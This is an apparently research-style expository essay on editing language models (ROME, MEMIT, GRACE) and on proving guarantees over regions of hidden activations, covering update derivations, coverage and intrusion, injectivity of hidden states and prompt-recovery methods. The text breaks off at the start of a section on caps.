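# Guarantees for language model edits stated over sets of hidden activations

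## How a language model is edited, and what a guarantee over activations states

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Its weights, the numbers set during training, determine those probabilities. When the model gives a wrong or outdated answer, retraining the whole model to correct it takes a lot of computation. Model editing takes less. Someone changes a small part of the weights directly, hoping to change the model's answers to some prompts and keep all its other answers the same. Researchers with a software engineering background call much the same thing repair.

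People who edit a language model usually check the edit on a sample of prompts. A guarantee is stronger because it is a proof that the edited model behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Such a set is hard to define in terms of texts, but it can instead be defined in terms of the vectors that the network computes from texts at the layer being edited.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit affected more than one memorised sentence. When they gave the edited model the opening "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", it continued with St. Peter's Basilica.

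### Tokens, layers and the MLP block

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues ran most of their tests, has 48 layers. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, each layer adds two terms:

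$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from token $i$ and the tokens before it. The term $m$ comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. After the top layer, the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last token. An activation is any vector the network computes at one layer and one token position for a given prompt.

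The edit goes into the MLP block of one layer, the edited layer. Leaving out the indices, that block computes

$$m = W\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a + h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the vector from the layer below and $\gamma$ normalises the sum. $W_{fc}$ maps the result to a vector with more entries, typically four times as many according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and $W$ maps the vector back to the original number of entries. The input to $W$ is the key vector $k$, and the output $Wk$ is the value vector.

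The names come from viewing the block as a memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each row of the first matrix as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the corresponding row of the second as the value that the block adds when the pattern is present. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text openings that matched each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for what these had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as texts that break off in the middle of a range of times. But a typical text matches hundreds of keys in a layer at once, so we shouldn't expect to learn what an activation means from a single entry.

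Meng and colleagues use "key" for the whole vector of match strengths that a prompt produces at one token. Such a key belongs to the prompt, whereas Geva and colleagues' keys belong to the model. The memory is then the matrix $W$ alone. It stores a set of key-value pairs if $WK \approx V$, where the columns of $K$ are the key vectors and the columns of $V$ are the values they should retrieve. Any matrix can serve as this kind of memory, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) relies on this to apply the method to Mamba, an architecture other than the transformer.

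To choose the layer and token, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the fact, then restored a few clean activations at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the name raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, with the peak in the middle layers. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by 1.6 points. They therefore edit $W$ in a middle layer (layer 18 in their main tests) and read the key vector at the last token of the name, which is "Tower" in the running example.

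### Deriving ROME's update

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) needs a key vector $k_*$ for the Eiffel Tower, a value vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", and a rule for writing the pair into $W$.

The key vector at "Tower" varies a little with the words before the name. ROME therefore runs the name through the model after each of twenty random openings, five or ten tokens long, and averages the resulting key vectors to get $k_*$. Because $k_*$ is an average, there may be no text whose key vector is exactly $k_*$.

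ROME uses gradient descent to search for the value, a vector that makes the rest of the network predict Rome when it replaces the MLP block's output at "Tower". A penalty term keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were before the edit, so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

Now the writing. Suppose that $W$ already stores its old pairs as well as a matrix can, meaning that it minimises the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

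$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

The new matrix $\hat W$ should minimise the same error, but subject to the condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$. A vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers handles the condition. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat W k_* - v_*)$ to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Write $C = KK^\top$ and subtract one equation from the other. What remains is $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and since $C$ is symmetric,

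$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The condition fixes $\Lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ must give $v_*$, so $\Lambda = (v_* - Wk_*)/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, and the full update is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Nobody knows the true $K$, the list of everything the layer has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 key vectors collected at all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles. The result is the uncentred covariance matrix of ordinary keys, since they do not subtract the mean. Its scale does not matter because it cancels in the fraction.

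The formula also settles what the edit does to any other key vector $k$. Multiplying out,

$$\hat W k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the numerator of $s(k)$ whitened similarity. It is the inner product of two key vectors with the inverse covariance matrix between them. The edit changes the output for every key vector $k$ by $v_* - Wk_*$ multiplied by $s(k)$, which is 1 at $k_*$ and can be 0.9, 0.3 or negative elsewhere. An edit about the Eiffel Tower can therefore also change the output for the Louvre.

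A two-dimensional example shows the effect of $C$. Let $C$ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so that ordinary keys vary a lot along the first axis and little along the second, and let $k_* = (2, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.5, 1)$ and the denominator of $s$ is 2. The key $(2, 0)$ has $s = 0.5$, so it receives half the change. The key $(2, -1)$ has $s = 0$, although the angle between it and $k_*$ is only about 53 degrees. Both vectors have a first component of 2, but keys tend to be large along that axis, so $C^{-1}$ gives it less weight.

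The derivation assumed that $W$ was already optimal, but a matrix trained to predict text may not be. Even without this assumption, the update is the change to $W$ that sends $k_*$ to $v_*$ with the smallest total squared change in the outputs for ordinary keys. This is the sense in which ROME protects everything else. The total is a sum over Wikipedia tokens, and it can be small even when the output for one particular key, such as the Louvre's, changes a lot. A small total therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit leaves the Louvre's output nearly unchanged.

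### What a repair specification is

Guarantees of that stricter kind come from work on repairing networks for tasks such as image recognition and aircraft collision avoidance. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) define a repair specification as a set of inputs $X$ together with a property that the repaired network's output must have on all of them. The property is a system of linear inequalities, $A\,N'(x) \le b$, where $N'$ is the repaired network. Such a system can express "the score for Rome is higher than the score for any other word".

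How much a guarantee covers depends on what kind of set $X$ is. In a point specification, $X$ is a finite list of points. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network of one input and one output, which gives −0.5 at the input 0.5 and −1 at the input 1.5. Their specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at 1.5. Their algorithm finds the smallest change to one layer's weights that achieves this, and the repaired network gives −0.8 and −0.2. It follows from their numbers that the repaired network computes $-1.6x$ for inputs between 0 and 1, so at 0.9 its output is about −1.44, where the original gave −0.9. That output is outside both permitted ranges, but the repair is still correct because the specification covers only the inputs 0.5 and 1.5.

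In a region specification, the set $X$ contains infinitely many inputs. For the same network, Sotoudeh and Thakur also require the output to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. They can prove such claims over polytopes (flat-sided shapes) for networks built from linear pieces. Their more realistic example uses an image of a handwritten digit and a copy of it blurred by fog. Each point on the straight line between the two is an image with an intermediate amount of fog, and one specification can cover the whole line.

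### Why text makes a poor domain

Text is discrete, so no such line connects two prompts. For example, no text lies a third of the way from "Eiffel Tower" to "Louvre". Checking every text is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens.

Text has no natural measure of distance. If we count changed words, "The Tokyo Tower is in" is one word away from "The Eiffel Tower is in", while "Gustave's iron lady on the Seine stands in", which also refers to the Eiffel Tower, is much farther away. Any ball around the original prompt that is large enough to include this paraphrase would also include the prompt about the Tokyo Tower.

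An edit can also be defined by meaning instead of distance. Yan and colleagues take a set $P$ of prompts that correspond to the subject and relation in question, and require the edited model to give the new answer for every $p$ in $P$. The definition doesn't specify which texts belong to $P$, and it is hard to see what could. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "Where would I go to see the Eiffel Tower?" surely belongs. "The half-size Eiffel Tower on the Strip is in" surely doesn't, since that tower is in Las Vegas. "The most famous tower in Paris is the" is a harder case. Meng and colleagues point out that their edits run in one direction, from the named subject to the fact about it, so changing a statement and its reverse takes two edits. Whether this prompt belongs to $P$ depends on whether the person making the edit wanted its answer to change too. Membership in $P$ therefore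 rests on what the edit is supposed to change, which has no formal definition.

In practice, researchers use a list of rephrasings instead. Meng and colleagues' CounterFact test set provides two paraphrases of each edited statement, made from hand-curated templates. Yan and colleagues asked a language model for ten rephrasings of each subject's name. Such a list is a reasonable way to test an edit, but it is a point specification. An eleventh rephrasing falls outside it, like the input 0.9 above.

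People who verify text classifiers ran into the same obstacle and worked around it. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes turning a sentence and several rewordings of it into vectors and enclosing these in a geometric shape. A prover can work with the shape, but the shape may not capture the sentence's meaning. The mismatch between the shape and the set of texts it is meant to represent is called the embedding gap.

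### The guarantee, written out

An edit to $W$ suggests where to put the shape. Changing $W$ affects the computation on a prompt only through the key vectors that the prompt sends into $W$. If two prompts produce the same key vector, $\hat W$ returns the same value vector for both, whatever the words were. So cut the model there:

$$p \;\longmapsto\; h = E(p) \;\longmapsto\; \hat W h \;\longmapsto\; D(\hat W h,\, c)$$

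$E$ is the map from the prompt $p$ to the activation $h$ that enters the edited matrix at the chosen token. The edit leaves $E$ alone, because everything in it comes earlier. $D$ is the downstream network, everything the model computes after the edited layer. The guarantee then has the form

$$\text{for every } h \in R,\ \text{the edited model satisfies } P$$

where from here on $P$ is a property of the output and $R$, the region, is a set of activations. For the Eiffel Tower $R$ might be a ball, all vectors within some distance of $k_*$, and $P$ might be "the score for Rome exceeds the score for Paris". No text appears in the statement. It is a region specification in Sotoudeh and Thakur's sense, except that the inputs are activations partway through the network.

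The letter $c$ stands for everything else that reaches the downstream network without passing through $W$ at this token, including the vector that the MLP block's output is added to and the vectors at all the other tokens. Information about the question being asked reaches the network through $c$, since in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" the words about location come after "Tower". The edited matrix also acts at every other token, so the edit shifts $c$ a little. A guarantee over $h$ must therefore either cover only the edited layer's output (for example, "$\hat W h$ is close to $v_*$") or state which values of $c$ it allows.

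The difficulty disappears at the very end of a network. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, split a text classifier into a fixed map, one repaired matrix and a fixed final stage, and they certify a radius around each repaired activation. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, repair toxic output in generative models, where there is no single right answer to write in as there is for the tower. One of their two methods edits the last matrix of all, the one that turns an activation into a score for each word. Downstream of it nothing is left but picking the highest score. For the activation $h_p$ at a repaired position they can then prove

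$$(w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{toxic}})^\top h_p \;\ge\; 0.1$$

for each toxic candidate that they chose to suppress, where $w_{\text{safe}}$ and $w_{\text{toxic}}$ are the rows of the edited matrix that score the two words. The inequality is exact, with no approximation anywhere. It is also a point specification. It holds at $h_p$, which one particular text produced, and the certificate leaves open what happens at the slightly different activation of a reworded text.

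A proof over $R$ applies to a prompt exactly when the prompt's activation lies in $R$. How useful the proof is for prompts therefore depends on two numbers that it does not establish. Coverage is the share of intended prompts whose activations lie in $R$, and intrusion is the share of unrelated prompts whose activations lie in $R$.

### Changing and preserving

An edit that makes a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still leave the model placing the Louvre in Paris. Sotoudeh and Thakur list two separate requirements for a repair. It should correct the network's behaviour on the faulty inputs and similar ones, and it should not change the network's behaviour on dissimilar inputs.

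In tests, an edit can do well on paraphrases and poorly on prompts about neighbouring subjects, or the reverse. CounterFact includes paraphrases and ten neighbouring-subject prompts for each edit. For an edit about the Eiffel Tower, the neighbours could include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. Meng and colleagues counted how often the edited GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one on paraphrases, and how often it assigned a higher probability to the old, correct answer on neighbours.

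| Method | New answer preferred on paraphrases | Correct answer preferred on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the target fact but also changed many of the model's answers about neighbouring subjects. Limiting how far each weight could move preserved the answers for most neighbouring subjects, but the edit then failed on half the paraphrases. ROME did well on both tests. However, these results are averages over 7,500 edits, each tested with two paraphrases and ten neighbouring subjects, and they give no guarantee for any new prompt.

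A guarantee has to make the same separation, with one region for each demand. The edited model must rank Rome above Paris throughout a region $R_{\text{change}}$, and its output must stay within some tolerance of the original's throughout a region $R_{\text{keep}}$. Hsu and colleagues' *FORGE* already imposes both kinds of constraint at single points. One family lowers the scores of toxic words at the repaired positions, and another keeps the top word unchanged on neutral prompts about weather, science and geography. Yan and colleagues arrive at two inequalities for keys. Whitened similarity to $k_*$ must stay above one threshold for every key that represents the edited fact, and the absolute value of that similarity must stay below another threshold for every other key.

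For an update like ROME's, $R_{\text{keep}}$ cannot be everything outside $R_{\text{change}}$. The factor $s(k)$ varies continuously, so a key vector just outside the ball around $k_*$ receives nearly the same change as one just inside. Any pair of regions for which the guarantee holds must therefore leave a band between them. Prompts can produce key vectors in this band, where the guarantee doesn't apply and the model may answer Rome, Paris, or something else.

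## What a single key vector reveals about the prompt

The smallest region a guarantee can cover is a single point, $R = \{k\}$. The key vector at the end of the subject's name depends only on the name and the words before it, so this point covers a vast number of prompts that differ only in what follows the name. It misses almost every rewording that changes the words before the name.

### One point covers every continuation

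Attention in GPT-style models is causal, meaning that it never draws on later tokens. Meng and colleagues write the attention term as

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

The initial vector $h_i^{(0)}$ is the sum of a vector for token $i$ and a vector for its position, so it depends on no other token. Suppose that after layer $l-1$ every vector depends only on the text up to its own token. Then $a_i^{(l)}$ does too, since it uses only vectors 1 to $i$. So does the MLP term, which uses only $a_i^{(l)}$ and $h_i^{(l-1)}$, and so does $h_i^{(l)}$, the sum of these three vectors. By induction this holds at every layer. The key vector $\sigma(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i + h_i))$ is an intermediate value in this computation, so nothing after "Tower" can affect the key at "Tower".

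Take an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and three prompts:

| Prompt | Text up to "Tower" | Key | Should the edit change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | The Eiffel Tower | $k_1$ | Yes |
| The Eiffel Tower was built by | The Eiffel Tower | $k_1$ | No |
| My aunt says the Eiffel Tower is in | My aunt says the Eiffel Tower | $k_2$ | Yes |

The region $\{k_1\}$ contains the first two prompts and every other text that opens with "The Eiffel Tower", up to the longest input the model accepts, provided the next characters don't change how the name splits into tokens, as the "s" in "The Eiffel Towers" may. The region therefore includes a prompt whose answer should stay the same, and no smaller region would exclude that prompt while keeping the first. The region also leaves out the prompt with the aunt, although its question is the same as the first prompt's. The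 three extra words in that prompt move "Tower" to a later position and give attention more text to draw on, and both change the key.

### The subject's key does not identify the relation

If "is in" and "was built by" share a key, the edited matrix returns the same value vector for both. This is consistent with Meng and colleagues' hypothesis about factual recall, in which the MLP block at the end of the name produces a vector holding many properties of the subject, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The value vector would then have to hold both the tower's location and its builder, and the words after the name would determine which one the model uses.

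ROME replaces the whole vector. The relation enters the method only through the search for $v_*$, and the penalty term in that search protects the model's description of the Eiffel Tower as a tower but not its information about who built it. One of Meng and colleagues' samples shows how this can go wrong. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

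Reading the key at a later token would make it depend on the relation, since "was built by" would already be in the text. But when Meng and colleagues ran ROME at a range of layers and tokens, edits at tokens before or after the end of the name generalised poorly, spilled over to other subjects, or both. The subject's last token therefore remains the usual place to edit, and a guarantee has to distinguish relations through the values it allows for $c$, the other inputs to the downstream network.

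The shared key causes a worse problem when editing two facts about one subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of updating both Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. The two edits have the same key $k$ but need different values $v_1$ and $v_2$, and no matrix can map $k$ to both. With ROME, the second edit sets $\hat W k = v_2$, so the first edit is kept only if $v_2$ also encodes the first fact.

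MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once, doesn't require an exact match. It uses the update

$$\hat W = W + (V - WK)K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ and $V$ are now the keys and values of the new facts only. Put the same key in twice, with the values $v_1$ and $v_2$, and write $q = k^\top C^{-1} k$. The formula then reduces to

$$\hat W k = Wk + \frac{2q}{1+2q}\left(\frac{v_1+v_2}{2} - Wk\right)$$

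The output moves towards the midpoint of the two values, and nothing in the calculation makes that midpoint a good answer to either question.

The MEMIT-Merge variant avoids the clash by searching for one value vector that gives the right answer for all the edited relations together. Liu and colleagues found that such a vector is fragile. They added random noise to the value vector, using 200 samples and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured how much it tolerated before accuracy fell below a threshold such as 90%. The limit averaged about 92.9 for facts edited alone and about 23.3 for facts edited jointly. For joint edits, a guarantee that depends on the output staying near $v_*$ would therefore have about a quarter of the margin. These are averages from random noise, though, and a proof would have to hold for the worst direction, where the margin could be even smaller.

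### Averaging over prefixes

ROME averages its key over random openings because of prompts like the aunt's. Keys for the same fact stay fairly close when the wording changes, but they are not equal. Liu and colleagues report average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 between statements, questions and instructions.

Meng and colleagues tested how much the averaging helps. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of three success rates, on the edited statement, its paraphrases and the neighbouring subjects. The score was 86.1 with no openings and 89.2 with twenty. Further averaging made almost no difference, as sixty openings also gave 89.2 and adding openings fifty tokens long gave 89.3.

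The average has a neat property. The factor $s(k)$, which determines how much of the edit a key receives, is linear in $k$, so the keys $k_1, \dots, k_N$ that go into the average satisfy

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s(k_j) = s(k_*) = 1$$

The mean change across the texts used to compute the average is therefore exactly the full change. Individual texts can receive more or less, and a text with $s = 0.8$ is balanced by others with $s$ above 1.

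Almost certainly, no prompt produces $k_*$ itself. A model with a limited input length accepts finitely many prompts, so it can produce only finitely many keys, and $k_*$, which is an average of keys, would have to equal one of them. Probably no input to the MLP block gives $k_*$ either, whether or not that input comes from a text. The vector that enters $W_{fc}$ has $d$ entries and the key typically has about $4d$, so all the keys the block could produce lie on a surface of at most $d$ dimensions inside a much larger space. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ bends that surface, and the average of points on a bent surface usually lies off it, just as the midpoint of two points on a circle lies inside the circle.

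ROME's one exact guarantee, $\hat W k_* = v_*$, therefore holds at a point that real prompts don't reach. The region $\{k_*\}$ has zero intrusion but also zero coverage, so a proof over it would apply to no prompt. The key of the bare name, by contrast, is a reachable activation and covers every text that opens with "Eiffel Tower", but the edits that used such a key scored three points lower. For a guarantee about prompts, a region centred on $k_*$ must extend at least to the nearest real keys.

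### Can two prefixes share a key?

If two different prefixes could land on exactly the same key, a single point would cover both. The closest published result concerns hidden states, the vectors $h$ that pass from layer to layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts give different hidden states with probability one. Let $r(p;\theta_T)$ be the vector at the last token of prompt $p$ after the top layer, where $\theta_T$ stands for all the weights after $T$ steps of training. Then, with probability one over the random starting weights,

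$$p \neq p' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(p;\theta_T) \neq r(p';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The theorem applies to causal transformers with a finite vocabulary, at least four entries in each hidden state and at least one attention head per layer. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and each step can use a single example, a batch or the whole dataset. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near each point. This is true of the activation function GELU but not of ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

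The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights, $g(\theta) = \|r(p;\theta) - r(p';\theta)\|^2$. This function is real-analytic because its parts are. A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a density lands in with probability zero. So it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers and assign different starting vectors to the two endings. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can attend to the first mismatch and copy the difference forward. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of measure-zero sets still has measure zero.

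The paper shows that the argument for the untrained model also holds after any finite number of training steps. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't map a set of positive measure to one of measure zero, except from starting points that themselves have measure zero. The weights therefore still have a density, as the argument requires.

Real models don't meet these conditions exactly. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with variants such as Adam. Computers store each weight with finitely many digits, so the set of all weights they can represent has measure zero. A result that holds outside a set of measure zero therefore doesn't strictly apply to any model on a computer. Someone could also deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

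Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from sources including Wikipedia, web pages and code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. No pair in any of the models came within their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results, over 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions in this test, or when they stored the weights of several models at four or eight bits.

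The key vector lies inside the MLP block, after the normalisation and the nonlinear function, so it is not a hidden state in this sense and the theorem doesn't cover it. Both steps can map different vectors to the same output. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, so adding the same number to every entry of a hidden state doesn't change the key, and GELU gives the same output for some pairs of different inputs. Distinct hidden states could therefore in principle share a key.

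The proof method seems to carry over. The key at a given token is also a real-analytic function of the weights, so if one choice of weights gives two prefixes different keys, almost all choices do. Nikolaou and colleagues' constructions already make the vectors entering an MLP block differ, and it shouldn't be hard to choose a $W_{fc}$ that preserves the difference after $\sigma$. This is a sketch, not a published theorem. If it holds, a reachable point covers exactly one prefix and all its continuations.

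### Recovering the prompt

If different prompts always give different hidden states, the states determine the prompt, and someone could try to recover it from them. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, does this one token at a time. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at the next position. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary $\mathcal V$, it needs at most $T|\mathcal V|$ attempts, and it uses gradients to try likely candidates first.

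SipIt recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. SipIt was equally accurate on four-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

SipIt needs the states at every position of a layer, but a region at the edited layer concerns one vector at one position. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that their theorem makes it possible in principle to recover the prompt from the final state alone, but they leave an efficient algorithm for this to future work. So in general, nobody can efficiently compute which prefix, if any, produced an arbitrary point in a region. Computing the key for a given prompt takes only one run of the model.

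A second recovery method, from July 2026, is sensitive to how thoroughly it searches. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also work through the positions in order, using all the top-layer states of GPT-2 small. Instead of testing real tokens throughout, they let an input vector vary freely until it reproduces the target state, then look for a nearby token. With 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5%. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but doubling the steps alone raised the rate to about 84%. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison and was much faster.

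Most of the errors were on the most common tokens, such as "the", "of" and the comma. The input embeddings of these tokens are all distinct, but they lie in a crowded region where many point in nearly the same direction, so a tiny error in the search is enough to select the wrong neighbour.

### Distinct keys can still be close

Injectivity guarantees only that the distance between two prompts' states is greater than zero, so states that differ by $10^{-9}$ satisfy the theorem just as well as states that differ by 100. Since the number of prompts is finite, any injective model has some smallest distance, but the theorem gives no way to calculate it. SipIt's tolerance for noise depends on this distance, because SipIt recovers the right token if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

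The smallest distances that Nikolaou and colleagues found among their 100,000 prompts vary widely with the model and the layer:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

A ball of radius 0.1 around one prompt's state would therefore contain at least one other prompt's state in the first layer of Llama, but might contain no other prompt's state from the sample in the middle layer. These distances are between hidden states, and distances between key vectors could differ.

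The theorem also has no connection to meaning, since it holds even for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about Paris or towers. It therefore can't imply that a paraphrase lies closer to the original prompt than a sentence about the Louvre does. When a region is larger than a point, finding out which prompts fall inside it requires testing the trained model.

### Whether membership survives the edit

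An edit to one layer doesn't change the answer to that question for any fixed prompt, because it changes only $W$, which acts on the key after the model has computed it. So anyone can run the original model on a prompt, record its key and check whether the key lies in $R$, and the result will still be correct after the edit. The same is true of coverage and intrusion on a fixed list of prompts. These results also remain correct after any number of further edits to $W$.

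It fails when an edit spans several layers, as MEMIT's do. Suppose the edit changes the output matrices of layers 5 and 6, and let $\delta_i$ be the change in the MLP output of layer 5 at token $i$. The vector passed up to layer 6 is then $h_i^{(5)} + \delta_i$, and the key in layer 6 becomes

$$k_i' = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i' + h_i^{(5)} + \delta_i)\big)$$

where $a_i'$ is the new attention term, which also reflects changes at earlier tokens. A key that lay inside a region at layer 6 before the edit may now lie outside it, or the reverse. The shift is likely to be largest at the end of the edited subject's name, where the edit is meant to change the output. Membership at the upper layer is therefore least stable for the very prompts that the edit concerns. Only the lowest edited layer keeps its keys. For the others, someone could edit from the bottom up and recompute the keys after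 each layer, or prove a bound on how far they can move.

An edit can also change which keys occur, because it can change what the model writes. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model then wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. If the same text mentions Liberty Island again, the key at the second mention depends on everything before it, including the lake. A single-layer edit doesn't change the key for that exact text, and a monitor could compute it as the text appears. But the unedited model might never have written that text, so a list of prompts collected before the edit may not include it. Coverage and intrusion measured on the unedited model's writing can therefore be wrong for the edited model's writing, even though every key on the list is still correct.

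## Balls, caps, half-spaces and subspaces as regions of activations

A region that covers more than one wording of the text before the subject's name must be larger than a point, so it needs a shape. Some editing methods specify the shape. GRACE applies each edit inside a ball of activations, and the detector neuron applies it inside a cap, a small round patch on a sphere. ROME and AlphaEdit have no such boundary. They change a weight matrix, and the matrix algebra determines which key vectors the change affects and how strongly.

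### Balls: GRACE's codebook

GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), edits a model without changing its weights. It wraps one layer in an adaptor that can replace the layer's output. The adaptor holds a codebook, a list of edits that each consist of a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model made the error. The value is the vector to output instead, trained with 100 steps of gradient descent to make the model give the right answer. The radius sets how close to the key another activation must be for the edit to apply.

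Given an activation $h$, the adaptor finds the nearest key $k_i$ by ordinary Euclidean distance and compares that distance with the key's radius $\varepsilon_i$:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| < \varepsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the unedited layer, and Hartvigsen and colleagues call the second case deferral. The output is exactly $v_i$ inside the region and exactly the original output outside it. ROME, by contrast, has a band of half-edited activations between the edited and unedited ones.

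The adaptor checks only the key nearest to an activation, so the region for an edit is the part of its ball that is nearer to its own key than to any other. If an activation lies inside one key's ball but is closer to a second key with a smaller radius, the adaptor may defer.

In text generators, GRACE reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and replaces the output only there. It can therefore distinguish "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "The Eiffel Tower was built by", which share a key in ROME. But any rewording of the prompt, before or after the name, moves the activation, so the ball has to be large enough to contain the new position.

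The radii change as edits accumulate. Suppose that the model makes a new error, and that its activation lies at distance $d$ from the nearest key $k_i$. In the pseudocode, a new ball starts with a radius of $\varepsilon_{\text{init}}$, the method's one setting for the size of regions, and there are three possibilities:

- If $d > \varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_{\text{init}}$, a new ball would not overlap the old one. GRACE adds a key at the new activation with radius $\varepsilon_{\text{init}}$.
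- If the balls would overlap and both edits have the same answer, GRACE expands the old ball to radius $\varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_{\text{init}}$ and adds no key.
- If the balls would overlap and the answers differ, GRACE splits the space between them. It adds a key at the new activation and gives both keys the radius $d/2$.

A split can undo an earlier expansion. For example, if the activations lie on a line and $\varepsilon_{\text{init}} = 1$, the first error, at position 0, gets a ball of radius 1. A second error with the same answer occurs at 1.8, so GRACE expands the ball to radius 2. A third error, with a different answer, occurs at 2.6, so GRACE adds a key there and sets both radii to 1.3. The first ball no longer contains the second prompt, which is only 0.8 from the new key, so the model gives the second prompt the third prompt's answer. GRACE cannot detect this error because it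 never stored the position 1.8. A guarantee about a GRACE region therefore applies only to the codebook at one moment and has to be rechecked after every edit.

How often balls expand depends on the task. On a question-answering set, 1,000 edits to the model T5 needed only 137 keys. When Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected false sentences in biographies written by a language model, nearly every correction was unique, and 1,392 edits to GPT2-XL needed 1,341 keys. Most of these balls would never have expanded beyond the initial radius, so $\varepsilon_{\text{init}}$ largely determined what they covered. A larger initial radius covers more rewordings and more unrelated prompts.

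### Caps: the detector neuron

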